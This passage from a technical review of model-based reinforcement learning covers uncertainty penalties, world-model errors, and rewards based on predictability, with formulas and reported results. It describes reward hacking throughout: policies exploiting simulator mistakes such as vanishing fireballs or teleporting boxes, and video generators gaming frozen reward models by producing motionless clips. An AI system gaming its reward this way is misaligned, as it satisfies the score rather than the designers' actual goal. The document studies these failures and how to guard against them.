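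$$G^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat T(\cdot\mid s,a)}[V^\pi(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(\cdot\mid s,a)}[V^\pi(s')].$$

Over a whole rollout, these effects add up exactly to the gap between the two returns:

$$J_{\hat T}(\pi)-J_T(\pi)=\gamma\sum_{s,a}\hat F^\pi(s,a)\,G^\pi(s,a),$$

where $\hat F^\pi$ is the discounted number of visits in the model. Nobody knows $V^\pi$, but if rewards lie between 0 and 1, it lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. The size of $G^\pi$ is then at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the total variation distance between the model's prediction and the truth. Now suppose that the uncertainty score $u(s,a)$ is never smaller than this distance. Then

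$$J_T(\pi)\;\ge\;\sum_{s,a}\hat F^\pi(s,a)\,\big[r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)\big],\qquad \lambda=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

The right-hand side is the penalised return in the model, which a designer can estimate without running the policy in the real environment. If a policy's penalised return is 50, its real return will be at least 50. Training the policy to maximise the penalised return raises this lower bound.

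The bound also limits how much good behaviour the penalty can rule out. If $U(\pi)$ is the total discounted uncertainty that a policy $\pi$ meets in the model, the policy's return in the model may be up to $\lambda U(\pi)$ below its real return, and the penalty subtracts another $\lambda U(\pi)$. The best policy under the penalised reward is therefore at most $2\lambda U(\pi)$ worse in reality than any other policy $\pi$. If the recordings came from a competent operator and the model is accurate along the operator's usual paths, the learned policy can't be much worse than the operator.

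These strong conclusions require a large penalty. With $\gamma=0.99$, the weight is $\lambda=0.99/0.01=99$. If the model is off by one percentage point at some step, the penalty there is 0.99, which nearly cancels the highest possible reward. As in the safe-horizon theorem, small errors have large effects when the policy has to look far ahead. In practice, engineers choose $\lambda$ by experiment and measure $u$ in other units.

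The condition on $u$ matters more. Training searches over policies, so $u$ has to cover the model's error everywhere the search might lead, not just where one fixed policy goes. Suppose five copies of the *Doom* model all learned from the same random play that a certain movement extinguishes fireballs. Their disagreement would be small, so the policy would keep almost all the reward from exploiting this error. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) mentions a different shortfall, that MOPO often fails to match an expert even when the data include the expert's own recordings.

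### Halting at the edge of the data

*MOReL* (2020), which appeared at the same time as MOPO, uses a cut-off instead of the gradual penalty. It classifies every state-action pair as known or unknown. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a pair is unknown if the ensemble's predictions differ by more than a threshold. An unknown pair takes the agent to an extra state called HALT, which it can never leave and where the reward is a large negative number, $-\kappa$.

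In the earlier example of the block, the five copies' predictions differed by 0.3 mm for an ordinary push and by 8 mm for a very fast one. With a threshold of 1 mm, the ordinary push counts as known and the fast one ends the rollout. Yu and colleagues suggest that the softer penalty has an advantage because it lets a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar states, whereas in *MOReL* a single unknown step ends the rollout.

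The guarantee for *MOReL* depends on when the best possible policy would first take an unknown step. According to *Offline Learning for Planning* (2020), that policy's return in the pessimistic model is close to its real return if the recorded starting states are representative, the model is accurate in the known region, and the expected value of $\gamma^{T}$ is small, where $T$ is the time of the first unknown step. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\gamma^{T}$ is 0.82 if the best policy leaves the known region after 20 steps, and 0.007 if it stays for 500. Adding recordings won't help if the best policy still leaves the known region early.

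*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ends a rollout at an unreliable step, but gives zero reward from then on. This deters a policy only if it could have earned more reward by continuing. In a task where every step has a negative reward, such as a fuel penalty, the policy could gain by reaching an unreliable step as soon as possible.

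### How strong the penalty should be

Li and colleagues varied the uncertainty penalty in experiments with ANYmal D, a four-legged robot that has to walk at a commanded speed. They used recordings of an expert policy and estimated uncertainty with a five-member ensemble. They then trained new policies in 4,096 imagined environments at once, for 100 steps per training round.

The policies mentioned earlier, which did well in the model but failed on the real dynamics, had trained with $\lambda$ at 0.5 or below. With $\lambda$ at 2.0 or above, the robot stood still or made small movements without getting anywhere, because this kept the five copies in agreement. At 1.0, the imagined reward rose steadily during training and the policy also walked well on the real dynamics. Li and colleagues plot the returns without giving numbers, so the sweep shows which settings did better but not by how much.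 Still, the useful range was narrow, since values of $\lambda$ only a factor of four apart failed in opposite ways.

The method also worked on a physical robot. Li and colleagues recorded about an hour of walking on the robot (180,000 transitions) and used only this data to train a policy, which then ran on the robot. The expert never fell or hit anything during the recordings, so the model had no examples of either. The penalty helped by keeping the policy within the narrow range of motion covered by the model's training data. Used this way, it penalises unfamiliar movements whether they are dangerous or harmless.

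Li and colleagues found that 1.0 was the right weight by testing the policies on the real dynamics. A designer who has only recordings cannot do that, and there may be no good substitute. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) trained models of a lunar-landing game on human play and used them for planning. The planner from some training runs collapsed in the real game, although other runs with identical data and settings worked. Smolyanskiy and Shock screened 108 summaries of the model and the recordings for one that could predict the collapse. None passed a statistical test, and the most promising failed on new runs.

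A more recent method lets a second network judge the imagined rollouts. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, train robot policies inside a large video generator that predicts eight frames at a time. To build the judge, they had the generator predict the outcome of recorded actions, compared its frames with the real ones, and trained a network to estimate the mismatch, $H$, without seeing the real frames. The reward then becomes

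$$\hat R=(1-\alpha H)\,R,$$

where $R$ is a separate network's estimate of task success, and $H$ runs from 0 to 1.

On 50 human-labelled clips, the judge gave a random hallucinated clip a higher score than a random clip without hallucinations 94 per cent of the time. A standard measure of image quality identified the hallucinated clip in only 31 per cent of such pairs, so the hallucinated clips tended to look better than the others. But the clips followed recorded actions, and the judge's accuracy may not carry over to actions that a policy has chosen for their reward.

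Chen and colleagues tested the trained policies on three groups of simulated tasks. These are the success rates:

| Tasks | Before training in the model (%) | Trained without the judge (%) | Trained with the judge, $\alpha=0.3$ (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spatial | 61.5 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Object | 36.3 | 49.6 | 52.2 |
| Goal | 48.2 | 64.0 | 61.6 |

Most of the improvement came from training in the model rather than from the judge. The judge clearly improved success on the Spatial tasks. On the Object tasks, the policy without the judge was ahead at an earlier point in training, with 54.2 per cent against 52.8. On the Goal tasks, the judge slightly reduced success until Chen and colleagues raised $\alpha$ to 1, which brought it to 66.2 per cent. The best strength therefore depended on the task here too. On a real humanoid robot, the policy trained with the judge succeeded in 32 of 40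 attempts, compared with 29 without it, a difference too small to mean much.

With a multiplicative penalty and $\alpha=0.3$, a fully hallucinated success ($H=1$) still receives 70 per cent of the reward, while an accurately simulated failure receives nothing. Training will then favour the hallucinated success unless the policy can find a real one. Subtracting a penalty instead can push the reward for a hallucinated success below that for an accurately simulated failure, but a large penalty makes the robot timid again.

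### A perfect model that breaks the method

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model with the true dynamics and left the rest of the training procedure unchanged. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so every uncertainty penalty falls to zero and the methods that use them become identical. Training failed completely in most of the environments they tried from D4RL, a standard benchmark for learning from recordings. If these penalties work by protecting the policy from model errors, training should have worked best with a perfect model.

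Sims and colleagues trace the failure to the length of the rollouts. Methods like MOPO start each imagined rollout from a recorded state and stop after a few steps, before errors can build up. They also train a network, $Q$, to estimate the return that follows each action, using the update

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,Q\big(s',\pi(s')\big).$$

The estimate for one state thus depends on the estimate for the next. Suppose a robot moves along a corridor by at most one cell per step, and every rollout starts in cell 0 and lasts three steps. The robot can reach cell 3 only on the final step. It never acts from there, so training never corrects the estimate for cell 3. If that estimate starts at 50, the updates (with $\gamma=0.99$) give cell 2 a value of 49.5 and cell 1 a value of about 49, even if the corridor contains no reward. The policy then heads for cell 3. Because one network produces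 all the estimates, raising the value of cell 2 can also raise that of cell 3, and the values can grow without limit.

Sims and colleagues call states like cell 3 *edge-of-reach*. On one D4RL task with a walking robot, training without a penalty made the value estimates grow exponentially. False rewards from the model could explain such values only if they were around 100 million per step, but the rewards the agent collected in the model stayed below 10 and were no larger than the true ones. In a simple test environment, correcting the estimates only at edge-of-reach states made training work.

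On this account, uncertainty penalties improve benchmark scores partly by accident. Edge-of-reach states are often far from the recordings, where the copies' predictions differ, so the penalty lowers these states' inflated values. As models improve, the predictions differ less and the penalty gives less protection. Sims and colleagues propose RAVL, which applies pessimism to the value estimates instead of the dynamics, and it kept working with a perfect model.

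This is a serious objection to citing benchmark results as evidence that model uncertainty finds a model's mistakes, but it cannot explain every failure described so far. The evolution strategy in the *Doom* experiment used no value estimates. It scored each policy by how long the policy survived in imagined games, and the fireballs vanished in those rollouts. With a weak penalty, ANYmal's imagined reward was itself high while the robot failed on the real dynamics. Model exploitation is therefore real, and a penalty can reduce it. However, the tests by Sims and colleagues suggest that most of the penalty's benefit on D4RL comes from controlling the value estimates.

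### Correcting the model with judgements

A penalty steers the policy away from the model's mistake but doesn't correct it. If the best behaviour lies in the region the policy has learned to avoid, the policy will miss it. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes correcting the model by asking people which of two imagined events is more realistic. This takes less skill than demonstrating how to drive a robot well, which few people can do, since almost anyone can see that a ball shouldn't pass through a wall.

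People comparing rollouts must be asked which is more realistic, not which is more successful. In one illustration, two rollouts in a maze reach the same goal, one in seven steps and the other in three by cutting through a wall. A person asked which is better at the task may choose the shorter route, and training on that answer would reinforce the exploit.

Each answer then adjusts the dynamics model directly. Let $\ell(\sigma)$ be the log-likelihood that the model gives to a piece of trajectory $\sigma$, which is its surprise with the sign reversed. The model's implied probability of preferring $\sigma^0$ to $\sigma^1$ is

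$$P(\sigma^0\succ\sigma^1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell(\sigma^0)-\ell(\sigma^1))}}.$$

Suppose the model gives a log-likelihood of −1 to a step through the wall and −3 to a step that stops at it. The correct step then has a preference probability of only $1/(1+e^{2})\approx0.12$. If the judge picks the correct step, training changes the model to raise that probability, which makes the step through the wall less likely under the model.

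One answer contains very little information. When Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained small models from nothing but such comparisons, they needed about a million labels to match what a model learns from 1,000 recorded transitions. *RENEW* therefore starts with a pretrained model and asks mainly about states where an ensemble disagrees. With 1,600 labels, it improved the share of correctly predicted transitions in mazes of every size tested:

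| Maze size | Pretrained (%) | Questions chosen at random (%) | *RENEW* (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

In the box-pushing puzzle *Sokoban*, questions about random states made the pretrained model worse even after 100,000 labels, while *RENEW* reduced its error by about a third. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suspect that random questions overwrite what the model already predicts correctly.

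A program that knew the true dynamics answered these questions in place of a person, so the labels contained no mistakes and didn't get worse through fatigue. The main results measure prediction error and uncertainty, so they don't establish that a policy trained in the repaired model exploits it less. *RENEW* uses the ensemble to choose the questions, so few of them will cover a mistake that all the copies share.

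### Letting the policy find the mistakes

Another way to find a learned model's mistakes is to let a policy exploit them. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) wanted a humanoid robot to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 16.5 hours of unstructured play on the real robot, then trained policies inside the model. In one imagined rollout, the policy moved the robot's hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it.

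They then ran the exploiting policies on the real robot, where the box presumably stayed on the table, and added the recordings to the training data. Seven rounds added 4.4 hours of recordings, with between 0.19 and 1.00 hours per round, and the model no longer produced these two illusions. The final policy lifted the box in eight of ten attempts on the real robot, compared with seven for a policy that imitated demonstrations. The eight successes are a result of the whole system, so we can't tell from them how much the added recordings contributed.

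This approach doesn't need an uncertainty score, because the policy's search finds the errors that matter for the task. This is useful because uncertainty can be a poor guide to error. Amigo and colleagues compared the spread of eight sampled futures with the actual error on 64 held-out trajectories. A spread-to-error ratio of 1 would mean that the two matched. The ratio was 0.665 for their large model and 0.275 for a smaller one, which they describe as "confidently wrong". A larger $\lambda$ can compensate if the spread is too small everywhere, but not if it is too small only where the model is wrong.

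The drawback is that a policy known to have learned nonsense has to run on real hardware. Amigo and colleagues limited each arm joint to 0.02 radians of movement per step. A fast or heavy machine might damage something before producing any useful data.

### Looking for mistakes before they cost anything

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Verifier*, look for mistakes without waiting for a policy to exploit them. Despite the name, the system checks a dynamics model's predictions and not an agent's behaviour. Liu and colleagues argue that uncertainty scores inherit the model's blind spots, since they are reliable where the model has plenty of data and unreliable where it has little. They therefore split a prediction into two parts that other networks can check:

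$$p(s'\mid s,a)\;\propto\;p(s'\mid s)\;p(a\mid s,s').$$

The first factor measures how plausible $s'$ is as the next state. A network can learn this from ordinary video, which is much more plentiful than recordings of robots with their commands. The second factor concerns which action would lead from $s$ to $s'$. Inferring the action is often easier than predicting the whole next scene, because an action usually affects only a small part of it.

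Suppose the video network generates a possible outcome in which a block tips over, and the second network infers that a push near the top would cause this. If the dynamics model predicts that the push will make the block slide instead, at least one of the three networks is wrong. The robot carries out the push with the largest mismatch between the proposed and predicted outcomes, and adds the real outcome to the training data. If the fault lies with the video network or the second network, the robot has only wasted a push.

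In small grid worlds, this method reduced prediction error about as much as an ideal method that chose actions by the model's true error, and it beat one that chose them by uncertainty. Liu and colleagues report that models needed about half as much data across nine tasks. In a simulated task with new objects and interactions, policies refined inside the improved models earned about 22 per cent more reward.

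Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, are more optimistic about signals from the model itself. They trained a 350-million-parameter video model on 200 simulated tasks and measured three signals. The first decodes a predicted latent state into an image, re-encodes it, and measures how far the result is from the original state. The second measures how much the prediction changes between successive steps of the process that generates it. The third compares predictions made from different random starting points. All three rise when a lot is moving in the scene, so Hansen and Wang divide each by the average amount of motion.

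On 9,000 held-out sequences, each of these signals had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with the model's rollout error, which was concentrated in situations rare in the training data. This is good evidence that the signals track this error on recorded behaviour, but no policy in this study was trained to keep the signals low.

Hansen and Wang did the opposite, and rewarded an agent for going where the first signal was high. On ten tasks that the model had never seen, the agent collected 50 trajectories each, and they retrained the model on the result. They then measured how well a planner did with each version of the model, on a scale from 0 to 1:

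| New data for the model | Planner's score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.276 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Agent seeking a high signal | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |

Each score is based on only three episodes per task, so the smaller differences may be noise. Still, without an expert to copy, the agent closed more than half the gap in score between the original model and the one trained on expert data.

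Reversing the sign also changes what happens when the uncertainty estimate is wrong. An agent that seeks uncertainty in the real environment may go where the estimate is too high, which wastes some data-collection time. If a policy is instead trained to avoid uncertainty inside the model, it may find places where the estimate is too low and can collect imaginary reward there, with no real outcome to correct it.

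## Training systems to score well on predictability

Methods that penalise uncertainty take their goal from a separate task reward. Some systems are instead rewarded for being predictable, so low surprise is all or much of their goal. How much this distorts their behaviour depends partly on how strongly they optimise. The weakest optimisation picks one of 16 finished videos, and the strongest trains an agent that can choose the situations in which it is scored.

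### Picking the least surprising video

Video generators often show physically impossible events, but the same prompt gives a different clip each time. Yuan and colleagues use this variety in a method called WMReward, which generates several clips and keeps the one that V-JEPA 2 predicts best. The score works much as in the tests on recorded clips, with a sliding window of 16 frames, the first eight of which are context. If $\hat z_k$ stands for the predicted vectors of the other eight frames and $z_k$ for their actual ones, the reward for a clip $x$ with $K$ windows is

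$$r(x)=-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(1-\cos(\hat z_k,z_k)\big),$$

so a perfectly predicted clip gets 0 and any mismatch lowers the reward. Yuan and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, which makes it a surprise. Their rule of keeping the clip with the highest value works only with the sign restored.

They tested the method on PhysicsIQ, a benchmark that compares a generated five-second clip with a recording of what really happened. Its score depends mainly on whether things move in the right places at the right times. These are the scores when the generator starts from a single image and a text prompt, and each selection method picks one of 16 clips:

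| Generator | No selection | V-JEPA 2 surprise | VideoMAE pixel error | Qwen3-VL judge | Qwen2.5-VL judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| vLDM | 27.76 | 32.90 | 29.42 | 28.51 | 26.21 |
| MAGI-1 | 29.77 | 36.56 | 29.95 | 30.21 | 24.99 |
| Wan 2.2 | 38.26 | 44.39 | 37.91 | 38.51 | 37.58 |
| Sora 2 | 42.30 | 46.43 | 42.94 | 42.54 | 38.69 |

Surprise clearly worked better than the language-model judges. The newer judge added less than half a point for three of the four generators, and the older one made all four worse. But both judges had only seven or eight billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about the best language models of late 2026.

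V-JEPA was nearly perfect on simple matched clips but poor at judging clips one at a time. Selecting among the 16 candidates is close to the matched setting because they all start from the same image, so a busy background raises the surprise of each by a similar amount.

Selection also limits how far the score can lead the generator astray. If $p(x)$ is the generator's probability of producing a clip and $F(r)$ is the chance that another clip has a lower reward, the probability of ending up with $x$ is

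$$p^*(x)=N\,p(x)\,F(r(x))^{N-1}\le N\,p(x).$$

With $N=16$, selection makes no clip more than 16 times as likely as before. Suppose motionless clips always get the highest reward. If one clip in a thousand is motionless, selection returns a motionless clip at most 1.6 per cent of the time. If one in ten is motionless, it does so about 81 per cent of the time. The PhysicsIQ scores suggest that selection didn't return many motionless clips. A motionless clip has no moving regions to match those in the recording, but for MAGI-1 the overlap that counts both place and time rose from 0.146 to 0.239.

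Yuan and colleagues also tried using the gradient of the reward to steer each clip while the generator was still removing noise from it. This took about five times as long and changed the PhysicsIQ score by no more than 0.2 points. Steering helped in some cases when they combined it with selection. For example, when MAGI-1 continued a three-second recording, its score rose from 55.22 to 60.34 with selection alone and to 62.00 with both.

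Human viewers agreed less strongly that the clips had improved. They judged the selected and steered clip in each PhysicsIQ pair more physically plausible in 54.9 per cent of comparisons for MAGI-1 and 53.1 per cent for vLDM, excluding ties. Each comparison had 198 judgements, so the standard error is at least 3.6 percentage points and neither result is clearly different from an even split. The preference was stronger on 100 clips from another benchmark, VideoPhy, at 59.3 per cent for MAGI-1 and 56.2 per cent for vLDM. Yuan and colleagues also report an accuracy that counts a tie as half a win. Counting ties this way should pull the result towards 50 per cent, but the accuracy for MAGI-1 on VideoPhy is 69.6 per cent, so this figure and the 59.3 per cent can't both follow their stated formulas.

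V-JEPA 2 never receives the text prompt, so it cannot judge whether a clip follows it. On VideoPhy, where a language model does the scoring, selecting from eight clips raised the share of MAGI-1's clips that passed on physics from 25.0 to 32.8 per cent, but lowered the share that followed the prompt from 54.4 to 45.3 per cent. Human viewers noticed little or no drop in how well clips followed the prompt. If the drop is real, though, some of the gain in physics came from choosing clips that did something easier than what the user had asked for.

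The method also failed on abrupt events, such as a bottle overflowing or a lit match making a balloon explode, and on mirrors and siphons. The explosion is hard to predict from the frames just before it, so a clip in which the balloon stays intact despite the match could well get a higher reward.

### When training makes the clips stop moving

Training changes the generator itself, so the factor of 16 no longer limits the damage. If each round of training makes motionless clips slightly more common, the next round starts from that higher rate.

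*CoRe* (2026) documents a similar process with a different reward. It trained a reward model on pairs of videos, one preferred to the other, then froze it and trained a generator to score well. Over 1,000 steps, the reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while a measure of motion in the clips fell from 68.06 to 27.78. By step 500, the frozen model's average score was 0.753 for generated videos and only 0.554 for real ones, even though the generator was also still training on real video. Without the real video, its clips blurred by about step 15 and collapsed by step 100.

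*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists motionless clips among the known results of over-optimising visual generators. Rewarding low surprise should make the problem worse, because the next frame of a motionless clip is the easiest to predict.

### Subtracting the prediction for a robot that does nothing

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PAVXploreRL*, ran into this problem while training a generator to simulate robots. Their generator receives past frames and a sequence of commands, and produces the frames that should follow. For recorded commands, they compare its output with the real video. They also want it to show what clumsy commands would do, so they alter the timing and size of recorded movements. No real video exists for these altered commands, and a version of V-JEPA 2 retrained on robot data fills the gap. The reward is

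$$r(A)=-\lVert E(x)-P(A)\rVert_1,$$

where $E(x)$ is the encoding of the generated frames and $P(A)$ is what V-JEPA 2 predicts from the starting frame and the commands $A$.

This reward favoured clean, motionless clips. The remedy uses a second prediction, $P(A_0)$, for a robot that receives no commands to move. The generated clip should be close to the first prediction and far from the second:

$$R=-\lVert E(x)-P(A)\rVert_1+\lambda\,\lVert E(x)-P(A_0)\rVert_1 .$$

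Suppose a real movement contains details that V-JEPA 2 can't foresee, such as exactly how a cloth folds. A correct clip may then be slightly further from the prediction than a motionless one:

| Clip | Distance from $P(A)$ | Distance from $P(A_0)$ | $R$ with $\lambda=0$ | $R$ with $\lambda=0.8$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot moves correctly | 0.50 | 0.90 | −0.50 | 0.22 |
| Nothing moves | 0.45 | 0.10 | −0.45 | −0.37 |

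Without the second term the motionless clip wins, and with it the correct clip wins easily.

To choose $\lambda$, Wang and colleagues scored 12 versions of each scene with the reward function. These included the real recording, the generator's attempt, noisy and slowed-down copies, and a clip that repeated the first frame. With $\lambda=0$, the real recording never ranked first, although a random choice would have put it first about 8 per cent of the time. With $\lambda=0.8$, it ranked first in 82 per cent of cases. With $\lambda=1$, the figure dropped to 67 per cent, perhaps because a stronger term also rewards movement that the commands didn't call for.

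The term mattered much less in training. After 1,000 steps, removing it raised the error in how far things moved from 0.310 to 0.328, close to the 0.333 from training on pixel comparisons alone. The generator lost most of the benefit of the extra rewards but didn't collapse. V-JEPA 2's prediction error also rose, from 0.373 to 0.409, whereas successful gaming would have lowered it. This is probably because only about 10 per cent of training used altered commands. The other 90 per cent compared the clips with real video, and a motionless clip does badly there if the real robot moved.

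Two human evaluators also compared clips from the trained and untrained generators for each of 100 scenes, without knowing which was which. They judged the trained generator's clip more physically plausible in 60.5 per cent of comparisons and less plausible in 22.5 per cent, with ties in the rest. This is better evidence than a lower V-JEPA 2 error would be, because the generator wasn't trained on the evaluators' judgements. But the comparison measures the combined effect of all the rewards.

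### Scoring only the part that should change

*PhysForce* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds two different remedies. Its generator shows how a scene responds to a push or wind. It first learns from about 27,000 videos with labelled forces, then trains on V-JEPA's prediction error using 100 ordinary videos filmed with a static camera.

The first remedy concerns the background. V-JEPA divides a video into small patches, and most patches in a typical scene show things that don't move. A separate network estimates how strongly each patch $i$ is changing, which gives a weight $w_i$. If $e_i$ is the prediction error in that patch, the reward is

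$$R=-\frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Suppose 90 of a clip's 100 patches are background with an error of 0.1, and the other ten show a rolling ball. The ball's patches have an error of 0.3 if it rolls plausibly and 0.5 if it doesn't. A plain average over all the patches gives 0.12 for the plausible clip and 0.14 for the implausible one, a difference of 0.02. Putting all the weight on the ball's patches raises the difference to 0.2, which is ten times as large.

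The weights don't solve the problem of motionless clips, though. If the ball never moves, its patches might have an error of only 0.1, which is lower than in either rolling clip. The network also estimates the weights from the generated clip, so the generator can influence which patches' errors count most in the reward.

The second remedy, the Dynamic Gate, therefore uses measures that don't depend on V-JEPA to reject clips before they can earn any reward. A clip must meet thresholds for image quality and for stability from frame to frame. When the motion test is active, it must also have between 60 and 150 per cent of the motion that the generator produced before this stage of training. The generator makes a group of six clips for each scene, and at least two must pass or training skips the scene. Up to the final version of the generator, 110 of 184 groups met this requirement.

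A rejected clip has no effect on training, so the generator isn't penalised for making it. Nor does the gate remove the incentive for less motion among clips that pass. A generator could in principle drift down to the 60 per cent limit and stay there. It didn't, as the results show:

| Version | Direction, new scenes | Direction, familiar scenes | Motion, new scenes | Motion, familiar scenes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
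| Before training on V-JEPA's error | 0.625 | 0.652 | 2.06 | 1.31 |
| Full method | 0.782 | 0.697 | 2.49 | 1.45 |
| Without patch weights | 0.592 | 0.417 | 1.54 | 1.25 |
| Without the gate | 0.621 | 0.536 | 2.21 | 1.36 |
| Without the ordinary videos | 0.622 | 0.409 | 0.89 | 0.47 |

The direction columns show how well the motion agrees with the applied force, where 1 is perfect agreement. The motion columns give the average movement in pixels per frame.

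Training on V-JEPA's error makes the generator better at following the direction of the force, in both new and familiar scenes, when both remedies are used. If either is missing, the generator does worse than before training. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a surprise reward can be harmful on its own but useful with the right safeguards.

The figures only partly support Xu and colleagues' reason for the gate, which is that static or degraded clips would otherwise earn high rewards. Without the gate, motion in new scenes was still stronger than before training, so the clips did not become static on average. Motion fell when the experimenters removed the patch weights, and fell furthest when they removed the ordinary videos. Varied training scenes may therefore do more to prevent static collapse than a rule against static clips.

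The optimisation was also brief. Xu and colleagues kept the version from update 55, and each update used only 12 clips. By then the average reward had risen from −0.302 to −0.292. Nobody has tested whether the gate's fixed limits would still work under much longer training. Collisions also remain a weakness. In one clip, a yellow ball starts to move before the red ball hits it.

### Agents that look for familiar states

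A generator can lower its surprise only by changing its clips, but an agent can also go somewhere quieter. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents whose only goal was to avoid surprise. The score does not come from a dynamics model. It comes from a model of the states that the agent has visited so far in the episode, and the reward for reaching state $s_t$ is

$$r_t=\log p_{t-1}(s_t),$$

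where $p_{t-1}$ is that model just before the visit. Suppose an agent has spent nine of its first ten steps in a corner and one in a doorway. A simple count gives the corner a probability of 0.9 and the doorway 0.1, so the next step earns −0.11 in the corner and −2.30 in the doorway. Each further step in the corner makes the corner more familiar still. In the earlier example of a retrained verifier, a policy made a simulator bug unsurprising by repeating it. Here the same feedback is part of the design.

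Agents trained this way learned to play *Tetris* and to dodge fireballs in *Take Cover*, the *Doom* scenario described earlier. They also kept a simulated humanoid from falling off a cliff. They received no reward for any of these tasks. In *Tetris*, new pieces keep arriving and the board fills up unless the player clears it, so a player who wants a familiar board has to play well.

The policy also receives the current state of the familiarity model as an input, which lets it accept some surprise now in exchange for less later. In one maze, enemies chase the agent until it reaches a room they cannot enter. The doors on the route are in different places each time, so going there is more surprising than staying put, but the room itself is less surprising once the agent arrives.

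All of these environments are *unstable*, meaning that surprising things happen unless the agent prevents them. Berseth and colleagues concede that in a static environment the method "may trivially find low entropy policies". This is the dark-room objection again, and these agents have no prior expectation of being fed and active that would make a dark room surprising. They avoid trivial policies because they have to work to get a dark room. In an illustration, a robot standing outdoors in changeable weather builds a shelter, which is a kind of dark room. The safe room in the maze is another. Going there counts as success because the designers wanted the agent to escape, but it would be a failure if they had wanted a map of the maze.

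Berseth and colleagues propose distinguishing the two kinds of environment by comparing how much the states vary under a surprise-minimising policy, a random policy and a novelty-seeking policy. In a static environment, the states vary hardly more under the random policy than under the surprise-minimising one, so minimising surprise teaches the agent almost nothing. The table with the block is a static environment, because the block stays where it is until the arm pushes it.

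### Likelihood under expert video

A designer can put the goal into the model instead of relying on the environment. Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a video model only on recordings of experts and then froze it. Their method, VIPER, rewards an agent for making its own camera images likely under that model:

$$r_t=\ln p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})+\beta\,r_t^{\text{expl}}.$$

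The second term is a bonus for exploration. If the experts all walk, standing still should be unlikely, at least once walking has begun.

Escontrela and colleagues use a weighted coin to explain why they need the bonus. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, 1,000 tosses usually give about 600 heads, but the single most likely sequence is 1,000 heads, which practically never happens. An agent that could choose the outcomes and was rewarded only for likelihood would choose heads every time, averaging a log-likelihood of $\ln 0.6=-0.51$ per toss. One that reproduced the real mixture would average −0.67, so it would get less reward for behaving like the coin.

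Adding the entropy of the agent's own behaviour corrects this. The entropy is 0 for the agent that always chooses heads and 0.67 for the one that reproduces the mixture, so the totals are −0.51 and 0. In general, this sum is the negative of the KL divergence from the agent's behaviour to the experts', so it is highest when the two match. But if the entropy's weight $\beta$ is 0.1 instead of 1, the best policy chooses heads 98 per cent of the time. VIPER also uses an exploration bonus in place of the entropy, so it doesn't guarantee a match.

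VIPER worked well on most of the 28 tasks, which ranged from simulated walking to Atari games. It came close to expert performance on the 15 control tasks. On six robot-arm tasks it beat an agent trained on the real task reward, because that reward came only after a long sequence of correct actions.

The robot-arm tasks also produced a static collapse, despite the expert videos and the bonus. The video model gave high likelihoods to recordings in which nothing moved, and the policies trained on it rarely moved either. Escontrela and colleagues suspect that the frames were too close together and the arm started slowly in the demonstrations, so neighbouring frames were almost identical and "no change" was nearly always a good prediction. Keeping only every fourth frame fixed the problem. Suppose the arm moves 1 mm per frame in the demonstrations and the model predicts its position with a standard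 deviation of 2 mm. Staying still then lowers the log-likelihood by $1^2/(2\times2^2)=0.125$ per step, which may be hard to distinguish from other variations. Over four frames the expected movement is 4 mm, and the loss is 2 with the same standard deviation.

Details unrelated to the task can also disturb the reward. In the expert recordings of *Pong*, the opponent's score was always zero. When the opponent scored during training, the scoreboard showed a number that was unlikely under the model, and the agent's play grew erratic. Hiding the scoreboard made its play steadier.

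### Rewarding the prediction instead of the behaviour

All these systems can lower their surprise by changing what happens, either in a clip or in the environment. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes a method, RWML, that leaves no such option. A language model first tries out tasks in a text environment, such as finding a mug in a simulated house. The experimenters store each action with the observation that followed. Later they show the model the history and the action, and it has to predict the observation. A separate embedding model turns the prediction $\hat s$ and the real observation $s$ into vectors, and the reward is

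$$r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } 1-\cos\big(E(\hat s),E(s)\big)<\tau,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\tau$ is a fixed threshold.

The actions and their results are recorded before this training starts, so the model can't increase its reward by choosing actions with more predictable results. An agent rewarded for accurate predictions while it acts could do so, for example by looking at the same empty table repeatedly. RWML also discards most transitions that are easy to predict. A second copy of the model tries to predict each one ten times, and if it consistently succeeds, the transition has only a 10 per cent chance of staying in the training set.

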